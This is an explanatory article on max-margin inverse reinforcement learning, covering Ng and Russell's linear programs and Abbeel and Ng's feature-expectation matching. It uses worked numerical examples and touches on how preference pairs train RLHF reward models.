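# Max-margin inverse reinforcement learning and its use on preference data

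## Inferring a reward from behaviour or from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the observed behaviour of a person, an animal or a machine. A reward function is a rule that assigns each situation a number according to how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, so any method needs a way to choose among them. Max-margin methods choose the reward function under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. Researchers first developed these methods for small simulated worlds and for tasks such as driving. More recently, some have applied the same idea to language models, where the data are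 pairs of texts, one better than the other.

### The forward problem

Both directions use the same model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, suppose a woman cycles to work and time is divided into ten-minute steps. At each step she is in one of five states: at home, on the main road, on the canal path, waiting at the canal's swing bridge, or in the office. At home she can choose the main road or the canal path; everywhere else her only action is to continue. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and they depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier (hence "Markov"). From the main road she reaches the office in one step. From the canal path she also reaches it in one step on half of all mornings, but on the other half the bridge is open for boats and she loses a further step. Once in the office, she stays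 there.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, in each state. "Always take the canal" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the front door". The reward function R assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the rewards that come later, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards for someone who follows it:

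V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following π from then on.

Much of the IRL literature assumes that the reward is linear, a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). Arora and Doshi (2018) describe the field in these terms in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the cyclist example, the reward could have two features: traffic, which equals 1 on the main road and 0 elsewhere, and travelling, which equals 1 on the road, on the path and at the bridge, and 0 at home and in the office. If she dislikes both equally, with weights of −1 and −1, and γ = 0.9, a step on the main road has a reward of −2, and the main-road policy has a value of 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. The canal policy has one certain step at −1 and, half the time, a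 second one, so its value is −0.9 − 0.5 × 0.81 = −1.305, and it is optimal by 0.495.

### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the reverse problem in 1998. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a literature review, gives his definition as determining an agent's reward function from its behaviour over time and a model of its environment. For example, an observer who has the cyclist's map, knows how often the bridge opens, and sees her take the canal every morning tries to infer her weights.

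One of Russell's reasons for wanting a solution was scientific. Nobody can look up the reward function of a human or an animal, so a computational model of either has to treat it as an unknown. An observer may know that the agent cares about speed and cost, for example, but not how much of one it would give up for the other. Another reason, Arora and Doshi report, was that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. A slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless even if the preferences behind it still hold.

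Two years later, Ng and Russell added an engineering motive, which was that a recovered reward can be used to build an agent that behaves well in the same domain. They called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that Alexander quotes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Driving is the standard example. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an encyclopedia entry, Abbeel and Ng (2017) list speed, following distance, lane preference, frequency of lane changes and distance from the curb among the things that a good driver balances, and note that engineers often spend a lot of effort adjusting such trade-offs by hand. A record of good driving is much easier to get than a formula for it. The approach has since been applied well beyond toy problems. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic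 Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

The problem as stated, however, is ill-posed. If both of the cyclist's weights are zero, every policy has a value of zero, so taking the canal, taking the main road and tossing the coin are all optimal. A reward of zero everywhere therefore "explains" whatever she does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this difficulty degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for every version of the problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point about any constant reward. If every state, including the office, has a reward of 5, then every policy has the same value,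 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50.

Throwing out the constant rewards does not help much. The canal beats the main road whenever −0.9w₁ + 0.405w₂ is positive, where w₁ is the weight on traffic and w₂ the weight on travelling. If she dislikes both, that only requires her dislike of travelling to be less than about 2.2 times her dislike of traffic. Weights of (−1, −1) fit her behaviour, and so do weights of (−1, −2). This matters as soon as something changes. Suppose the bridge now stands open for boats every morning, so that the canal always takes two steps. With weights of (−1, −1) she should keep to the canal, at −1.71 against −1.8. With weights of (−1, −2) she should switch to the main road, at −2.7 against −3.42. Two observers who agreed on everything they had seen would now make opposite predictions, and the ability to predict across such changes was one of the main reasons for wanting the reward in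 the first place. (Some formal results say when further observations settle the matter.)

### Margins, norms and slack

Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the rewards that fit the observed policy, one that separates that policy as sharply as possible from the others. They offered this as a natural heuristic and did not claim that the true reward must have this property. A closely related idea in classification is easier to draw.

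Suppose the cyclist sorts some past trips into good and bad. Each trip is a point whose coordinates are its time in traffic and its total time, in units of ten minutes. The good trips are (0, 3) and (1, 2), and the bad ones are (2, 4) and (3, 3). A linear classifier gives each point z a score f(z) = w·z + b and predicts "good" when the score is positive, so the points with a score of zero form a straight line that separates the classes. Many lines separate these four trips. The vertical line at 1.5 units of traffic does, but two of the trips lie only 0.5 from it. The sloping line on which the two coordinates add up to 4.5 also does, and every trip lies about 1.06 from it. The distance from the line to the nearest point is called the margin, and no other line has a larger one for these trips. A wide margin helps because a new trip that differs slightly from an old one will probably fall on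 the same side.

The weights need a bound because a point's score grows with their size, while its distance from the line does not. Weights of (−1, −1) with b = 4.5 produce the sloping line and scores of +1.5 and −1.5. Multiplying the weights and b by ten leaves the line unchanged but makes the scores +15 and −15. An algorithm that maximises the gap in scores would therefore never finish, because it could always multiply again. One remedy is to cap the norm (length) of the weight vector w at 1, in which case scores and distances coincide. The other is to require every point to score at least 1 in the right direction, then find the shortest w that achieves this. Here that gives weights of (−2/3, −2/3) with b = 3, which produce the same line. The two remedies are interchangeable as long as some line separates the data.

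Often no linear score fits all the labels. Suppose the cyclist also calls a fifth trip good, at (3, 4), even though it was slow and full of traffic. The point (2.5, 3.5) lies halfway between the two bad trips and also on the segment that joins two good ones, (1, 2) and (3, 4). A linear score would have to be both negative and positive at that point, so no line can satisfy all five labels. The usual solution is to let each point miss its requirement by some amount, called its slack, and to minimise the total slack together with the norm of the weights. A constant multiplies the total slack to set how much it counts relative to the norm. Under the weights just given, the fifth trip scores −5/3 where it should score at least 1, so its slack is 8/3.

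For any given weights, the least slack a point needs is the amount by which it falls short of the required margin, or zero if it does not fall short. This quantity is the hinge loss, max(0, M − x), where M is the required margin and x is the point's score, counted as positive on the correct side of the line. With M = 1, a score of 2 gives a loss of 0, a score of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.6, and a score of −1 gives a loss of 2. A point on the correct side therefore still incurs a loss if it is too close to the line, but once it has the required margin, moving it further away does not reduce its loss.

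We can infer rewards from trips by replacing the labelled points with differences between the policies' discounted totals. The canal policy has a discounted total of 0 for traffic and 1.305 for travelling, while the main-road policy has 0.9 for each. Subtracting the main-road totals from the canal totals gives d = (−0.9, 0.405), and the reward must satisfy w·d ≥ M. The offset b cancels because it would be added to both sides of the comparison. The margin is there to rule out the zero reward, which fails this requirement for any positive M.

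In the same example, under a norm bound of 1, the weights with the widest margin point in the direction of d and are about (−0.91, 0.41). The second weight is positive because the canal takes longer on average, which implies that the cyclist enjoys every extra minute on the bicycle. An observer who ruled out a positive weight on travel time would get (−1, 0), which implies that she doesn't mind how long the trip takes. Neither is guaranteed to be her actual reward. Maximizing the margin selects one solution from infinitely many, but the quality of that solution depends on the alternatives in the data and on the assumptions the observer has built in.

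### Demonstrations and preference pairs

The cyclist's mornings are demonstrations, in which an expert acts and an observer records the states and actions. The record leaves out the alternatives she turned down, so the method has to work out what other policies would have done, which takes a model of the environment or at least a simulator. Demonstrations also require an assumption about how well the expert acts. Suppose she takes the main road one morning in five. If she is strictly optimal and the model is complete, she must be indifferent between the two routes, but that isn't the most natural explanation. Rawat and Rust describe how economists who estimate similar models interpret such behaviour differently. They assume that the person responds to things the observer cannot see, perhaps rain in this case, so a deterministic choice looks random to the observer.

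To make a preference pair, someone compares two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and marks one, o+, as better than the other, o−. The data therefore include the alternative, and nobody has to simulate it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their research programme on the assumption that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. If they are right, people can teach a system to do things that they could not do themselves, whereas a perfect imitator can only perform as well as the person it imitates. They also observe that acting out a wish is a clumsy way to communicate it. It is much easier to ask for coffee at eight every morning than to make it oneself for several days in a row and hope that the machine works out the pattern. They acknowledge that their assumption has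 exceptions, since judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be no easier than giving it. A pair also carries less information than a demonstration in one respect, because it ranks two outputs without showing whether either is good.

Developers use such comparisons to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs that a model has produced for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the outputs they preferred. The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that produces a single number. Its training loss usually comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference a logistic function of the score difference. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the original model so that its outputs score highly, usually with a penalty for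 differing too much from its initial version. The learned reward replaces human judges during this stage because far more outputs need a score than people could read.

The losses used on preference pairs developed from the first IRL algorithms through a few changes to the same constraint. In 2000 Ng and Russell wrote it as a linear program, in which the observed policy has to do better than its alternatives by as much as a bounded reward allows. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the linear reward and used it to learn the task that an expert had demonstrated. Two years later Ratliff and colleagues made the required margin larger for alternatives that differ more from the expert's behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and so are unlikely to clearly beat every alternative.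 According to Rawat and Rust, limitations of this kind motivated the turn to probabilistic methods. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, returned to the margin for language models. They treat a model that has been through RLHF as the expert, take o+ from its outputs and o− from those of the model before that training, and ask for a reward with R(o+) − R(o−) ≥ δ, where δ is a positive margin. They fit this reward with a loss that is steeper for pairs in the wrong order.

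## The linear programs of Ng and Russell

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* contains three algorithms. The first needs the expert's complete policy on a finite set of states and finds a separate reward for each state. The second also needs the complete policy, but it can handle infinitely many states because it assumes that the reward is linear in known features. The third needs only a finite set of trajectories, which are records of the states the expert visited and the actions taken there. All three use linear programming, which maximises a linear function of some unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Here the unknowns are the rewards or the weights on the features. Standard software quickly solves linear programs with thousands of unknowns, and it cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best because linear programs have no such solutions.

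### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Suppose an observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the expert's policy, which is the action the expert takes in every state. Ng and Russell derived a necessary and sufficient condition for a reward to make that policy optimal.

We can relabel the actions in each state so that the expert's choice is always called a1. P_a1 is then the matrix whose row s lists the probabilities of moving from state s to each state under the expert's action. P_a is the corresponding matrix for another action a. R lists the reward of each state, and V lists the value of each state under the expert's policy.

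The derivation starts from the Bellman equation, in which a state's value equals its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

V = R + γP_a1 V

Collecting the terms in V on one side gives (I − γP_a1)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R

The inverse exists when γ is below 1. Its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, so the formula multiplies these visits by the rewards and sums the results. This makes V a linear function of R, which is why a linear program can find R.

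A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action has an action value at least as high as that of any other action. The action value of a in state s is R(s) plus γ times row s of P_a V. Since R(s) appears on both sides of the comparison, it cancels, and dividing by γ leaves P_a1 V ≥ P_a V in every row. Substituting for V gives the theorem:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1

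*Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that all the inequalities are strict if and only if the expert's policy is the only optimal one. If an inequality holds with equality, another action is as good as the expert's, so an agent that maximises the recovered reward might choose that action instead.

In a simple example, the world has two states, A and B, and the agent can stay or switch in each. Moves never fail, and γ = 0.9. The expert switches from A to B and then stays there, so a1 means "switch" in A and "stay" in B. Action a1 leads to B from either state, and the other action leads to A. Both rows of P_a1 − P_a are therefore (−1, 1), and the theorem requires V_B − V_A ≥ 0. Starting in B, the expert collects R_B at every step, so V_B = 10R_B. Starting in A, the expert collects R_A once and R_B at every later step, so V_A = R_A + 9R_B. The difference V_B − V_A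 is R_B − R_A, so the condition reduces to R_B ≥ R_A.

This result is expected, since the expert moves to B and the reward must make B at least as good as A. The problem is still degenerate, because (0, 1), (−1, 1) and the constant reward (3, 3) all satisfy the condition.

### The program for a finite set of states

To choose among the rewards that satisfy the theorem, Ng and Russell combined two preferences. They wanted the expert's action to beat the next-best action by as much as possible in each state, and they wanted the rewards to be small, ideally zero in most states. Cevher (2020), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as looking for a reward that is both simple and robust. The program is:

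maximise Σ_s min_{a ≠ a1} [ (P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ] − λ‖R‖₁

subject to (P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every a ≠ a1, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every s

Here P_a(s) is row s of the matrix P_a. The bracketed expression is the gap between the expert's action and the action a, and the minimum over a selects the action closest to the expert's. The L1 norm ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and λ sets the penalty per unit of this sum. The bound R_max keeps the solution finite, as the norm bound did for the classifier in the previous section.

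Because Ng and Russell's objective uses the minimum gap, it counts only the gap between the expert's action and the next-best action. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) presents a simpler objective that adds up the gaps to all the other actions. The program could increase that sum by making a terrible action even worse, while the next-best action stayed close to the expert's.

The standard way to handle the minimum, which is not a linear function, is to add an unknown t_s for each state. Each t_s must be no larger than any of the gaps in its state, and the program maximises the sum of these unknowns, so each t_s ends up equal to the smallest gap. A similar trick handles the absolute values. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write the problem this way so that researchers can give it to an ordinary solver in about thirty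 lines of code. Not counting those for the absolute values, their version has 2mk inequalities for m states and k actions, or 200 for a grid of 25 squares with four moves.

They also argue that this old formulation has an advantage over most of its successors. Many later methods search for a reward in small steps and may reach different answers on different runs. Such variation is awkward in neuroscience, where researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what an animal is pursuing and then base further analyses and experiments on the estimate.

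In the two-state world, the gap in each state is R_B − R_A, so with R_max = 1 the program maximises

2(R_B − R_A) − λ(|R_A| + |R_B|)

Raising R_B from 0 to 1 gains 2 and costs λ. Lowering R_A from 0 to −1 also gains 2 and costs λ. If λ is below 2, both changes pay, and the program returns (−1, 1). If λ is above 2, neither does, and it returns (0, 0). At exactly 2, these two answers and everything in between are equally good. (The gaps in the program leave out the factor γ that would make them true differences in action value. Including it would move the threshold to 1.8.)

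Ng and Russell called such a jump a phase transition. Zhu and colleagues give a general formula for a value of λ at which zero becomes an optimal answer. If J(R) is the summed gap with its sign reversed, then

λ_max = min_{z ∈ ∂J(0)} max_s |z_s|

where ∂J(0) is the set of slopes that J has at R = 0. There may be more than one slope, because the minimum over actions can create a kink at that point. In the two-state world, J = 2R_A − 2R_B, its only slope is (2, −2), and the formula gives 2, as it should. Their recommendation for anyone who wants the simplest non-zero reward is to set λ just below the threshold. A bisection search can find that point by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

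The two-state world cannot show what happens before the threshold, because both rewards vanish together. The cyclist from the previous section makes a better illustration. She has a real choice only at home, where she takes the canal path instead of the main road. The two routes differ at the first step, and on half of all mornings also at the second, when she is waiting at the bridge and would otherwise be in the office. From then on they are the same. The gap at home is therefore

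R_path − R_road + 0.45(R_bridge − R_office)

The 0.45 is half the discount factor of 0.9. The program maximizes this gap minus λ times the L1 norm of the rewards. With R_max = 1 and λ > 0, it returns the following rewards.

| Penalty λ | Home | Main road | Canal path | Bridge | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Between 0.45 and 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

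As λ rises, the rewards of the states that contribute least to the gap drop to zero. With a small λ, the program gives waiting at the bridge a positive reward and the office a negative one, because the cyclist spends more time at the bridge and less at the office when she takes the canal route. A larger λ removes these odd rewards and leaves only the contrast between the path and the road. The home state never gets a reward, since she spends the same amount of time there on either route.

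### Large state spaces and the penalty for violations

When a state includes continuous quantities, such as a car's position and velocity, no table can list a reward for every state. The second algorithm therefore uses a linear reward and looks for the weights w₁, …, w_d on its features φ₁, …, φ_d. The values remain linear in the unknowns. If V_i is the value that the expert's policy would have with φ_i as the entire reward, then

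V = w₁V₁ + … + w_dV_d

Optimality requires that, from every state s, the expert's action lead to an expected next value at least as high as that of any other action. An infinite state space gives infinitely many of these inequalities, but a linear program can include only finitely many. Ng and Russell therefore sampled a finite set of states S₀ and imposed the inequalities only there, so they may not hold at other states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) instead writes the transition probabilities and the reward as infinite sums of basis functions. It derives a counterpart of Ng and Russell's 2000 theorem with infinite matrices and uses it to prove that its algorithm is correct.

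Even with sampling, a few chosen features may be unable to express any non-trivial reward under which the expert is optimal. Such a reward is often available when every state has its own separate reward.

For example, suppose an observer models a hiker with a single feature, altitude, whose weight is w. At nine of ten sampled points she chooses the path that leads to higher ground. At the tenth she goes down, perhaps to a spring that the model leaves out. For simplicity, let the gap be w at each of the nine points and −w at the tenth. A positive weight violates the inequality at the tenth point, and a negative weight violates the other nine. Only w = 0 satisfies all ten, so if the program required every inequality to hold, the one descent would force a weight that doesn't explain the nine climbs.

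Ng and Russell therefore turned the inequalities into a penalty in the objective:

maximise Σ_{s ∈ S₀} min_{a ≠ a1} p(gap between a1 and a in state s), with |w_i| ≤ 1 for every i

p(x) = x for x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 2x for x < 0

The program maximizes the sum of the gaps, counting negative gaps double. For the hiker, w = 1 scores 9 − 2 = 7, w = 0 scores 0, and w = −1 scores 1 − 18 = −17. The program therefore returns w = 1, despite one violation.

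If she had gone downhill at four of the ten points, w = 1 would have scored 6 − 8 = −2, and the program would have returned w = 0. When the gaps are equal and the factor is 2, a reward must violate fewer than a third of the inequalities to score higher than w = 0. A factor of 1 would raise that limit to a half, and a factor of 9 would lower it to a tenth. As the factor grows, the program comes closer to enforcing every inequality.

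The factor could be any number that is at least 1, since the theorem does not depend on its being 2. With such a factor, p(x) is the smaller of two linear functions, x and the factor times x, so the trick with the extra unknowns still works. With a factor below 1, p(x) would be the larger of the two, and the problem would no longer be a linear program. Researchers who later applied max-margin methods to preference pairs kept the factor of 2.

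The hinge loss stops changing once a gap reaches the required margin, but p keeps increasing, so one very large gap can outweigh many violations. Suppose the hiker's uphill gap at one point were 20w and the other nine gaps were −w each. The weight w = 1 would score 20 − 18 = 2, so the program would rank a reward that contradicts nine of her ten choices above a reward of zero. The bound on the weights limits the size of the gaps, but it does not prevent one large gap from outweighing many violations.

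Reward designers still use the linear form for much the same reasons. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) credits Ng and Russell with arguing that linear rewards are needed to keep the computation feasible, are usually sufficient, and allow an algorithm to relax constraints through penalties. Anything non-linear can go into the features. In the framework's own method, people state preferences, and each answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane. The remaining region contains the weights that agree with every answer. Ng and Russell's inequalities divide the space of weights in the same way, except that they come from the actions an expert did not take.

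### Working from trajectories

The third algorithm handles the case, often met in practice, where the expert's policy is not known explicitly and the observer has only some recorded trajectories. It keeps the linear reward and compares whole policies by their value from the starting state.

For a given set of weights, the discounted reward along a trajectory is the weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. Averaging those totals over the recorded trajectories estimates what Abbeel and Ng later called feature expectations, and the weighted sum of the averages estimates the expert's value. The estimate improves with more recordings. Over many mornings, the cyclist's discounted total for travelling averages 1.305. If an observer had recorded only three mornings, with the bridge open on one of them, the average would be 0.9 + 0.81/3 = 1.17.

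The trajectories contain no alternatives, so the algorithm has to generate some. The Gradient describes the procedure as a loop:

1. Start with a randomly generated policy as the only candidate.
2. Simulate each candidate policy many times and average the results to estimate its value as a function of the weights.
3. Solve a linear program for the weights that make the expert's value exceed the candidates' values by as much as possible. Ng and Russell apply p to each difference and again keep every weight between −1 and 1.
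4. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the resulting reward.
5. Add that policy to the candidates and return to step 2, stopping after a large number of rounds.

The fourth step improves the reward most, because it shows what someone with the current weights would do. Suppose the cyclist has a third option, a detour through a park that takes four steps and has no traffic. Its discounted total for travelling is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561, or about 3.095, compared with 1.305 for the canal.

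Suppose also that the random first candidate is the main road. The difference between the canal and the road is again (−0.9, 0.405), and the program returns weights of (−1, 1). These weights imply that she dislikes traffic and enjoys travelling, which is the same mistake as in the previous section.

Reinforcement learning now finds the best policy under these weights, which is the park detour because the weights reward travelling. The cyclist didn't take it, so it becomes the second candidate. The difference between the canal and the park is (0, −1.79), and the program now adds up the scores from both comparisons. The old weights of (−1, 1) would score 1.305 for beating the road and −3.58 for losing to the park, or −2.275 in total. Under weights of (−1, −1), the canal beats both candidates and the total is 0.495 + 1.79 = 2.285, the best possible within the bounds. The optimal policy under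 these weights is to take the canal, as the cyclist did, so further rounds change nothing.

The weights (−1, −1) match the ones the previous section assumed for her, but this is partly luck. Weights of (−1, −2), which scale down to (−0.5, −1) to fit the bounds, also make the canal the best of the three routes. The program selects (−1, −1) because it produces larger gaps. The optimum of a linear program can always be found at a corner of the permitted region, and here that corner is where both weights have reached their limit.

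The loop takes a lot of computation because every round requires solving a complete reinforcement-learning problem, and Ng and Russell gave no bound on the number of rounds. Parr tells his students that the proposal was not very practical or efficient but still an important first step. The loop has the advantage of producing a policy as well as a reward, and Abbeel and Ng built on this four years later.

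### The experiments

Ng and Russell tried their algorithms on three small simulated tasks. They knew the true reward in each task, so they could compare it with the recovered one.

Ng and Russell tested the first algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and has to reach the upper right, where the episode ends. It chooses one of the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction. Only one of the 25 states has a reward. With three alternatives to the expert's action in each state, the theorem produces 75 inequalities. The Gradient reports that the estimated reward became simpler as Ng and Russell raised λ. The task suits the method well because the L1 penalty favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, as the true reward was.

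Zhu and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger grid of 16 by 16, with five actions (the fifth is to stay put) and a 10 per cent chance of a random move. With λ = 2 and rewards of up to 100 in magnitude, their solver took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. The recovered and true rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85, on a scale where exactly proportional lists of numbers score 1 and unrelated ones score around 0. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94 per cent of states.

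The inequalities require the expert's action to be optimal in every state. Apart from rounding errors, the planner must therefore have chosen a different action in the remaining 6 per cent of squares, about 15, because the recovered reward made that action just as good as the expert's. The program did not recover the reward exactly even though it had the complete, exactly optimal policy and the true transition probabilities, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

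The second experiment was the mountain-car task, a standard test in reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill to the goal, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. The state is the car's continuous position and velocity. The true reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the goal, with no discounting. This constant reward is informative because the episode ends at the goal, so a faster car collects fewer penalties. Ng and Russell described the reward as a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. Position alone was sufficient because the true reward depends only on whether the car has arrived, but an observer who does not know the true reward could not be sure of choosing suitable features. Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation of all three tests,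 reports that the recovered reward has the same structure as the true one but gives no numerical measure of the fit.

Ng and Russell tested the trajectory algorithm on a continuous version of the grid. The state is a point in the unit square, and each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus some noise. The reward is 1 in the upper right corner, where both coordinates are between 0.8 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. This corner covers 4 per cent of the area, the same share as one state in the original grid. The episode no longer ends when the agent gets there, so a good policy has to keep the agent inside despite the noise. The features were again bell-shaped functions, now in two dimensions. Shaz-5 calls the solutions reasonable, again without a figure.

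These experiments show that the programs work when their assumptions hold. In all three, the expert was maximising a fixed reward, the observer had an accurate simulator, and the features could represent the reward at least roughly. Each of these assumptions would be doubtful for human demonstrations.

### Dynamics, experts and heuristics

The transition probabilities appear in every inequality of the first algorithm, so an observer who has them wrong will draw the wrong conclusions about the reward. For example, the cyclist's choice of the canal showed that her dislike of travelling was at most about 2.2 times her dislike of traffic. An observer who wrongly believed that the bridge was open every morning would put the limit at about 1.1 and rule out weights of (−1, −2), which fit her behaviour.

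Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much data a related method, a support vector machine with an L1 penalty, needs when the observer has to estimate the probabilities. They showed that for n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough to find a reward whose policy is optimal under the true probabilities. Doubling the number of states therefore raises this bound somewhat more than fourfold. The trajectory algorithm doesn't need the probabilities themselves, but it needs a simulator that behaves according to them.

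The assumption that the expert is optimal causes trouble even when the expert makes no mistakes. Suppose the expert in the two-state world repeatedly carries a parcel from A to B and walks back for another. This policy switches in both states. The inequality for A requires V_B ≥ V_A, and the inequality for B requires V_A ≥ V_B. The two values must therefore be equal, which happens only if R_A = R_B. The gaps are then zero, and any positive λ makes the program return a reward of zero. The expert had a sensible purpose, but it depended on whether the expert was carrying a parcel, which the model's states did not include.

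Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem with behavioural experiments in which an animal pursues several subgoals in turn. They split the recording into segments and applied the inequalities only to the states that the subject visited in each segment. They tested this on a simulated snake that chases a reward around a 48-by-48 grid. Each time the snake catches the reward, another appears elsewhere. The reward moved 48 times over 2,022 actions, and the program identified its location correctly in every segment. The policies for the recovered rewards matched 94 per cent of the snake's actions. However, the researchers gave the program the start and end of each segment, which an observer of a real animal would have to work out.

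Mistakes by the expert are harder to deal with. The first algorithm assumes that the expert preferred every action taken, even a mistaken one. The penalty p lets the other two algorithms override some of the expert's behaviour, but it was designed for features that are too limited and does not model when or why people make errors. The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for further research.

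There is also little reason to expect the true reward to have the largest gaps. The objective adds up the gaps over all states with equal weight, so a state that the expert almost never enters counts as much as one that the expert enters every day. It also favours rewards that make every decision look easy, whereas the cyclist's decision was fairly close. With her assumed weights of (−1, −1), and the rewards scaled down to fit the bound of 1, the gap at home is 0.275. The first algorithm with a small λ finds a reward with a gap of 2.9, more than ten times as large, because under that reward she dislikes her office. She would take the canal under either reward, and some pairs of rewards cannot be distinguished by any observation of her behaviour. Ng and Russell acknowledged that other heuristics might be useful too.

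## Matching feature expectations

The trajectory algorithm of 2000 searched for a reward and produced a policy along the way. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng made the policy the goal. They showed how to find a policy that does about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, without learning that reward. They call this apprenticeship learning.

The observer has the same information as in the trajectory algorithm. Copying the recorded movements would be enough for a robot arm that has to repeat one motion, but not for driving on a highway, where the traffic is different every time.

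### Why matching is enough

The feature expectations of a policy are its expected discounted feature totals, with one entry per feature:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

For the cyclist, these are the totals used earlier, (0, 1.305) for the canal and (0.9, 0.9) for the main road. If the reward is linear, the weights come out of the expectation, and the value of a policy is a dot product:

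V(π) = E[ w·φ(s₀) + γw·φ(s₁) + … ] = w·μ(π)

Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. A near match is almost as good. Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that μ(π) lies within a distance ε of μ_E. Then for every w with a norm of at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, so the length of the weight vector is also at most 1.

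The bound holds for every such w, so it holds for the expert's even when that w is unknown. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) replaces the original problem of finding the true weights with a more practical one, finding a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that matching is also necessary for such a guarantee. If μ(π) and μ_E differ, a reward whose weights point along the difference gives the two policies different values.

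### The max-margin loop

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for such a policy by building a short list of candidates, using the same kind of loop as the trajectory algorithm. Trying every policy is infeasible, since even a 5 × 5 grid with four moves has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵. The algorithm first estimates μ_E from the recordings and puts an arbitrary policy on the list. It then finds the weights, with a norm of at most 1, that maximize the margin t by which the expert beats every policy on the list. If t is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it adds the best policy for those weights to the list and repeats the search.

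A quadratic program finds the weights from μ_E and the listed policies' feature expectations μ₀, μ₁ and so on:

maximise t over t and w

subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_j + t for every policy j on the list, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

The 2000 algorithm summed penalised differences and bounded each weight separately, which kept the problem linear. Here t is the smallest difference, and the bound on the norm is quadratic. This is equivalent to finding the widest-margin line between one good point, μ_E, and the bad points, which are the listed policies, so a standard support vector machine can solve it.

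Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the loop to a contest between a classifier and an imitator. The quadratic program trains a classifier to distinguish the expert from all the policies found so far, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert. The classifier has to be trained against the whole list because the two could cycle forever if it were trained against only the latest policy.

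The margin also measures a distance. Suppose an agent draws one policy from the list at random before it starts and then follows it to the end. The feature expectations of this mixture are the average of the components' feature expectations, weighted by their probabilities. The largest possible t equals the distance from μ_E to the nearest point that any such mixture can reach. Once t is at most ε, some mixture is therefore close enough for the bound above to apply. A second quadratic program finds its probabilities λ_j:

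minimise ‖μ_E − Σ_j λ_j μ_j‖₂ subject to λ_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j λ_j = 1

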